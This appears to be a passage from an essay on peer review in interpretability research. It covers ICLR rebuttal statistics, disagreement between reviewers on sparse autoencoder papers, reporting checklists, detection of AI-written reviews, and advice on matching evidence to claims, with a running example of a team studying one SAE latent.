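Authors often answer a scope objection by saying that their paper is a case study. This can be a good defence, because a single case can show that something is possible or refute a general rule, and an in-depth study of one model may find things that a quick look at ten would miss. Facts about a commercial model that people rely on, like Claude 3 Sonnet, are also useful even if no other model shares them. Few people are as interested in the smallest version of ESM-2 itself, so a study of it is valuable mostly for what it suggests about larger models.

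The label "case study" has to appear where readers will see it. If the title and abstract refer to "language models", a sentence near the end saying that the experiments used one model doesn't make the paper a case study. Heap and colleagues changed the title of their paper on random transformers, which is more effective than adding such a sentence.

Calling the work a case study also doesn't excuse faults within it. The legal team still needs to run matched random ablations, even for a claim about one model.

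A reviewer may accept the narrower title and still find the result too small to publish. The authors can answer that objection about importance by explaining why this model or this latent matters. They shouldn't have to repeat the experiments on a second model, because they no longer make the broader claim.

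## What rebuttals change and what review misses

A team can narrow a paper's title in an afternoon, but most other objections require new experiments. At ICLR, the team has about two weeks to run them and persuade reviewers, who may not reply.

### Four kinds of reply

| Reply | What the legal team could do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Add seeds on a smaller model | Train five SAEs on a small model from the same family and repeat the search | Whether the 24-layer model behaves the same way |
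| Add a control | Ablate 100 latents matched to latent 7,041 | Whether a latent for "shall" would do as much damage |
| Narrow the claim | Replace "obligation" with "the word *shall*" in the title and abstract | Whether the smaller result is worth publishing |
| Argue that the request is misplaced | Explain that a more accurate probe doesn't contradict a claim about what layer 12 represents | Whether the abstract still promises a better detector |

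The first reply assumes that a small model can stand in for a large one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tested this for one simple component, attention heads that look at the preceding token, using nine separately trained copies of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, though somewhat earlier in the larger models, where they also became stronger. Their position varied between copies and even more between sizes. A small model may therefore be better evidence that a component exists in a larger one than of its strength or layer there.

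Trott was able to run all 36 models on a 2022 laptop because Pythia's developers had already trained and released them. The legal team could use the same models to vary the language model's seed, although it would still have to train an SAE on each.

Heap and colleagues' paper on random transformers is an example of the third reply. The abstract of the first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), says the results hold across model sizes and layers. The retitled version reports a wider gap between trained and random models when the models are small. A reviewer may not have asked for this change.

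### 74,000 reviews from ICLR

Kargaran and colleagues measured how often scores change, using more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. OpenReview overwrites old scores, so they saved the scores when the reviews came out and again after the rebuttal. The data cover all of machine learning, and the analysis doesn't separate interpretability papers from the rest.

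| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews whose score rose | 17% | 23% |
| Reviews whose score stayed the same | 81% | 75% |
| Reviews whose score fell | 1% | 1% |
| Acceptance rate if a paper's average rose | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Acceptance rate if it didn't change | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Most reviewers don't change their score, but a paper usually has four reviewers, so about half of the papers in 2025 ended with a higher average score. The most common change was from 5 to 6, the two borderline ratings.

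Nearly 20 percent of the papers ranked in the top 30 percent before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that rebuttals affect roughly one in five top papers, but this may give rebuttals too much credit. Many scores changed, mostly upward, within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had barely had time to answer but reviewers could already read each other's reviews. The effect of rebuttals is hard to separate from the effect of seeing other reviews without a comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other scores.

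To compare kinds of reply, they had GPT-4 label the strategies that authors used in a sample of 4,000 papers. They then fitted a regression that predicts whether a score rises, falls or stays the same. When a feature increases by one standard deviation, the odds of a rise relative to no change are multiplied by

$$e^{\beta_{\text{rise}} - \beta_{\text{same}}}$$

Clarifications backed by evidence have coefficients of 0.23 and −0.20, which raises the odds of a score increase by a factor of about 1.5. Vague defences multiply those odds by about 0.6, and promises of future work have no clear effect. Two things that authors can't control matter more. A higher initial score from the same reviewer cuts the odds to about a third, probably because there is less room to rise, and a higher average from the other reviewers multiplies them by 1.7.

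Kargaran and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Authors whose work is sound have more evidence to offer, so part of the 1.5 may reflect better papers. The coefficient for evidence was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over ten runs.

An added experiment helps only if the reviewer reads it. In 2025, reviewers joined the discussion for half of all reviews, but for 87 percent of the reviews whose score rose. The legal team should therefore open its reply with the result of the matched ablation instead of leaving it in a revised appendix.

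Reviewers often raise the same objections in other fields. Their most frequent complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines, too few data sets, missing ablations and poor reproducibility. Complaints about novelty were even more strongly linked to the overall rating than these were, so a paper can answer every experimental objection and still be rejected.

### After the reviews

Reviewers sometimes disagree sharply about sparse autoencoder papers. Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to ICLR 2025 and listed the interpretability papers and their scores in a public spreadsheet. The first 100 rows include 16 scored papers with sparse autoencoders in the title. For five of them, the highest and lowest scores differ by at least five points on a scale from 1 to 10.

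One of the five is *A is for Absorption*, which received 8, 3, 8 and 6. Its average of 6.25 is almost the same as the 6.26 average that Kargaran and colleagues report for papers accepted as posters. The paper nevertheless appeared at NeurIPS later in 2025 as an oral presentation. OpenAI's study of how SAEs scale also received a 3, along with two 8s and two 10s, and ICLR accepted it.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* received an average review score of 3.5, lower than the typical withdrawn paper. Rigg rated it 2.9 out of 3 for interest, praising its novelty and relevance but calling its methods and numbers "nothing to write home about". The spreadsheet doesn't record whether the scores came before or after the rebuttal. A few papers are too few to show how reliable reviewing is, but they do show why a rejection is weak evidence against a finding.

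Journals give authors more time to address objections than conferences, whose committees must decide within weeks. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* covers a paper that isn't about SAEs but uses a method similar to probing. Its authors compared image models by freezing them and training classifiers on their outputs for tissue slides. In the first decision letter, the editor reported that both reviewers liked the aim but had "serious concerns about the usefulness, methodology and completeness of the benchmarking" and questioned how the authors interpreted the differences in performance. The editor passed on the reviewers' suggestions for improvement, and the journal eventually published the paper.

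Published reviews can be incomplete. The *Peer Review File* for ProteinGuide, a method for guiding protein-design models, omits some text because the journal couldn't get one reviewer's permission to publish it.

Other arguments happen in public after a paper is online, such as the questions about InterPLM on PREreview and the reply to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. A second paper can include better experiments than a rebuttal, but readers of the first paper may never see them.

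### Checklists and error bars

Conferences try to catch some problems before review by having authors fill in a checklist. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other information about statistical significance. They can answer "yes" only if the paper does this at least for the experiments that support its main claims, and they should state which source of variation the error bars capture.

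Trott answered yes to the question about error bars and pointed to standard errors, confidence intervals and plots of the raw data. That answer is justified, since the study used nine copies of each model. But Trott reports in a footnote that the results about when the heads emerge held up under other ways of measuring attention, and the results about where they are did not. More seeds wouldn't reveal this problem, and the question about error bars doesn't cover it.

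The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) asks authors whether they report descriptive statistics such as error bars. It also asks whether readers can tell if a number is a maximum, a mean or "just a single run". Authors who ran an experiment only once can truthfully answer yes to the second question if they disclose that in the paper.

On the ACL form for their paper on feature consistency, Song and colleagues answered in a single line that error bars appear in several figures. They don't explain what varied between runs or how they chose the settings, so readers have to look for that in the paper. The choice matters because they kept the settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries.

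The legal team could also answer yes on both forms with only one SAE. It could resample its 1,000 clauses, report 91 percent accuracy with a standard error of 0.9 points, and state that the error comes from the choice of clauses. That answer would be true, but it would leave out the spread between retrained SAEs. It would be more useful in this field to ask how many separately trained SAEs, and how many separately trained language models, each result is based on.

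In its form, NeurIPS also asks authors to consider the scope of their claims if they used few data sets or runs, and says it will tell reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. Authors who doubt that reviewers will follow this instruction still have a reason to admit gaps, because a gap is usually harder to defend when a reviewer discovers it first.

### Leaked names and AI-written reviews

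ICLR's 2026 round shows how much a normal review depends on the discussion. According to ICLR's retrospective, the flaw that exposed people's names had existed since the start of the rebuttal phase, three weeks before someone exploited it. The organizers couldn't trust any score changed during that time, so they reverted to the earlier scores. They also gave the new area chairs extra time and banned community members who had harassed or threatened others or tried to collude with them.

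The organizers found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years, and they take this as a sign that their approach worked. The similarity is reassuring about the overall pattern, but it can't show that the new area chairs chose the same papers, because rebuttals and discussion normally change about a fifth of the papers in the top 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose's study of SAE seeds was accepted in this round, so its restored scores show what reviewers thought before the rebuttal but not whether the authors' answers persuaded them.

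Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, drawing on an article in *Nature*, reports that Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analyzed about 75,800 reviews from the same round. Pangram classified 21 percent of them as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

As a control, Pangram ran the same test on more than 10,000 reviews from ICLR 2022, before such tools were widely available. It classified none as fully AI-generated and 12 as edited with AI. The rate at which it wrongly labels reviews fully AI-generated is therefore probably below 0.03 percent. At that rate, such errors would account for only about 23 of the roughly 16,000 reviews flagged in 2026, so they can't explain the 21 percent.

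The control can't measure how much AI-written text the software misses, and people may write differently now that they read so much of it. The label also doesn't show who made the judgement. A reviewer who studied a paper for hours and had a language model turn rough notes into paragraphs could get the same label as one who uploaded the paper and pasted in the result. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the subject, so an independent test would carry more weight.

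ICLR ran two detectors of its own but gives no overall percentage. It told area chairs which reviews both detectors classified as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of possible low quality. The organizers didn't consider the detectors accurate enough to decide a case, and they didn't want to punish reviewers who used AI to word a sound judgement. ICLR allowed AI use as long as reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the content.

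Plagiarism Today also reports that fully AI-generated reviews were much longer than human ones and gave slightly higher scores, an average of 4.4 versus 4.1. Neither finding shows whether these reviews make more generic requests, which matters most to researchers submitting an SAE paper.

### What reviewers can fairly ask for

Strict requirements can favour groups with more hardware, because even reasonable requests add up for a small team. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE. At that rate, five seeds and three random controls would occupy a team's only graphics processor for four days, before any evaluation. If a second reviewer wants another language model and a third wants a larger dictionary, the team will run out of time, while a company with hundreds of processors could run everything overnight.

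Vague requests are worse because authors can't tell what would satisfy them. "The experiments should be more extensive" could mean more seeds, more models or harder clauses. If a reviewer instead writes "Please ablate other latents that are equally active on these clauses", the team knows what to run and which explanation it would rule out. In *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, Zou blames rapid growth for much of the inconsistency in reviews. ICLR's submissions rose by 47 percent in 2024 and another 61 percent in 2025.

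ICLR 2025 tried a system in which language models commented on randomly selected reviews. The system suggested how to make vague remarks more specific and pointed out where a paper might already answer a reviewer's question. Reviewers could ignore it, and it didn't write reviews or influence decisions. Its designers planned to compare the selected reviews with the rest, which is a better test than asking reviewers whether they liked it.

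Accepting weak evidence harms everyone who builds on it. A team may spend months on a new SAE design because it showed a false gain on one of the two SAEBench measures that Chanin advises against. The harm can also spread beyond research. Lan and colleagues argue that people who use AI in medicine or self-driving vehicles can't rely on interpretability findings that nobody can certify.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for particular requests than in general. Counting words, ablating matched latents and reporting accuracy separately for duties and permissions don't require a large computer, so lack of resources is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Retraining takes more compute, but calculating the smallest detectable gap can show in advance whether three more seeds could settle a comparison. If they can't, asking for them wastes time. The authors should then limit their claim to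 the SAEs they trained, and the reviewer should judge that claim.

### Reviewing after publication

Much of the checking in this field happens outside peer review. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a forum post, found that more than half of an SAE's latents were active on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs, and that almost all of these latents had nearly the same encoder weights. The same direction appeared in SAEs trained with other random seeds, so the author concluded that it came from the language model and wasn't an artefact of one SAE, but couldn't work out what it meant. The finding is useful to anyone training an SAE, but it isn't a complete paper, and few people would look for it in conference proceedings.

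Lan and colleagues want a public platform for such results, where people could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. Anyone could continue an unfinished experiment, and the platform would record who contributed what. It would supplement peer review. They hope researchers will take part because their reviews and replications would form a public portfolio, as programmers' contributions to shared code do.

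Researchers would also use the platform to propose guidelines and argue about them with evidence. One guideline might be that anyone who claims a latent represents a concept should check how often the latent misses examples of that concept. Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a fixed checklist, because a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

The most ambitious part of the platform would trace what each claim depends on. For example, if a paper claims that a new SAE is better because of its TPP score, the platform would link that claim to TPP. After an audit like Chanin's, it would lower its estimate of the claim's reliability and alert everyone following the claim. AI agents would help trace these links and rerun code, and people would check their work.

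Such a system might have exposed the conflict over group operations sooner. But someone would have to enter the links correctly. Experts may also disagree about how much a claim depends on one result, so a calculated probability could look more objective than the judgements behind it.

Getting people to take part is a more immediate problem. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no user base yet. A portfolio of reviews helps a researcher's career only if employers value it, and they have little reason to do so before many people use the platform. In 2025, ICLR reviewers joined the discussion for only half of the reviews, even though they had assigned papers and a deadline. Volunteers would probably concentrate on famous papers and leave the rest unchecked. Lan and colleagues also leave open who would govern the guidelines, how to enforce them, and how to verify claims about the largest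 models when exhaustive tests cost too much.

### Advice before submission

Authors can do much of this checking themselves. Neel Nanda, who co-authored two of the patching studies discussed earlier, gives recommendations in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He says they are aimed more at finding the truth than at getting papers into conferences, and most of his experience is in interpretability.

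He starts by matching the evidence to the strength of the claim. One trustworthy example, even one the team searched hard to find, is enough to show that a latent like 7,041 can exist. The team needs a wide range of cases to claim that language models generally have such latents. If it shows selected passages, it should add randomly chosen ones so that readers can see how typical the selection is.

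Nanda thinks weak baselines are especially common in interpretability. Authors often show that a method gets decent results, which supports only the claim that it works. To show that anyone should use it, they have to compare it with the best alternative and put real effort into tuning that alternative, which is hard when the new method is more exciting.

He also wants authors to record which predictions they made before seeing the results, though he warns that even this can mislead. In his own work on group operations, he predicted the algorithm before the main evidence came in, but later research supported a different explanation. He therefore recommends gathering several kinds of evidence and repeating the most important experiment with newly written code.

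His statistical advice is stricter than most reviewers'. He cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology experiments, in which 74 percent of findings with a p-value of at most 0.005 replicated, but only 28 percent of those between 0.005 and 0.05 did. For exploratory work, he suggests distrusting any result with a p-value of 0.001 or more.

That threshold is more practical for some tests in this field than for others. A test that compares the real result with random controls needs at least 1,000 controls to get a p-value below 0.001. Ablating 1,000 matched latents on 1,000 clauses takes a million short runs, which is feasible on a small model. Training 1,000 SAEs on randomized models would take about 12,000 hours at the speed given above, so in that case the team has to rely on the size of the gap between the real result and the controls instead of a p-value.

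Nanda admits that reviewers may not reward all this care. He values replications and well-founded negative results because they change what readers should believe, but many reviewers prefer something that looks new. He writes that he is free to put scientific value first, while other researchers face career pressure to publish.
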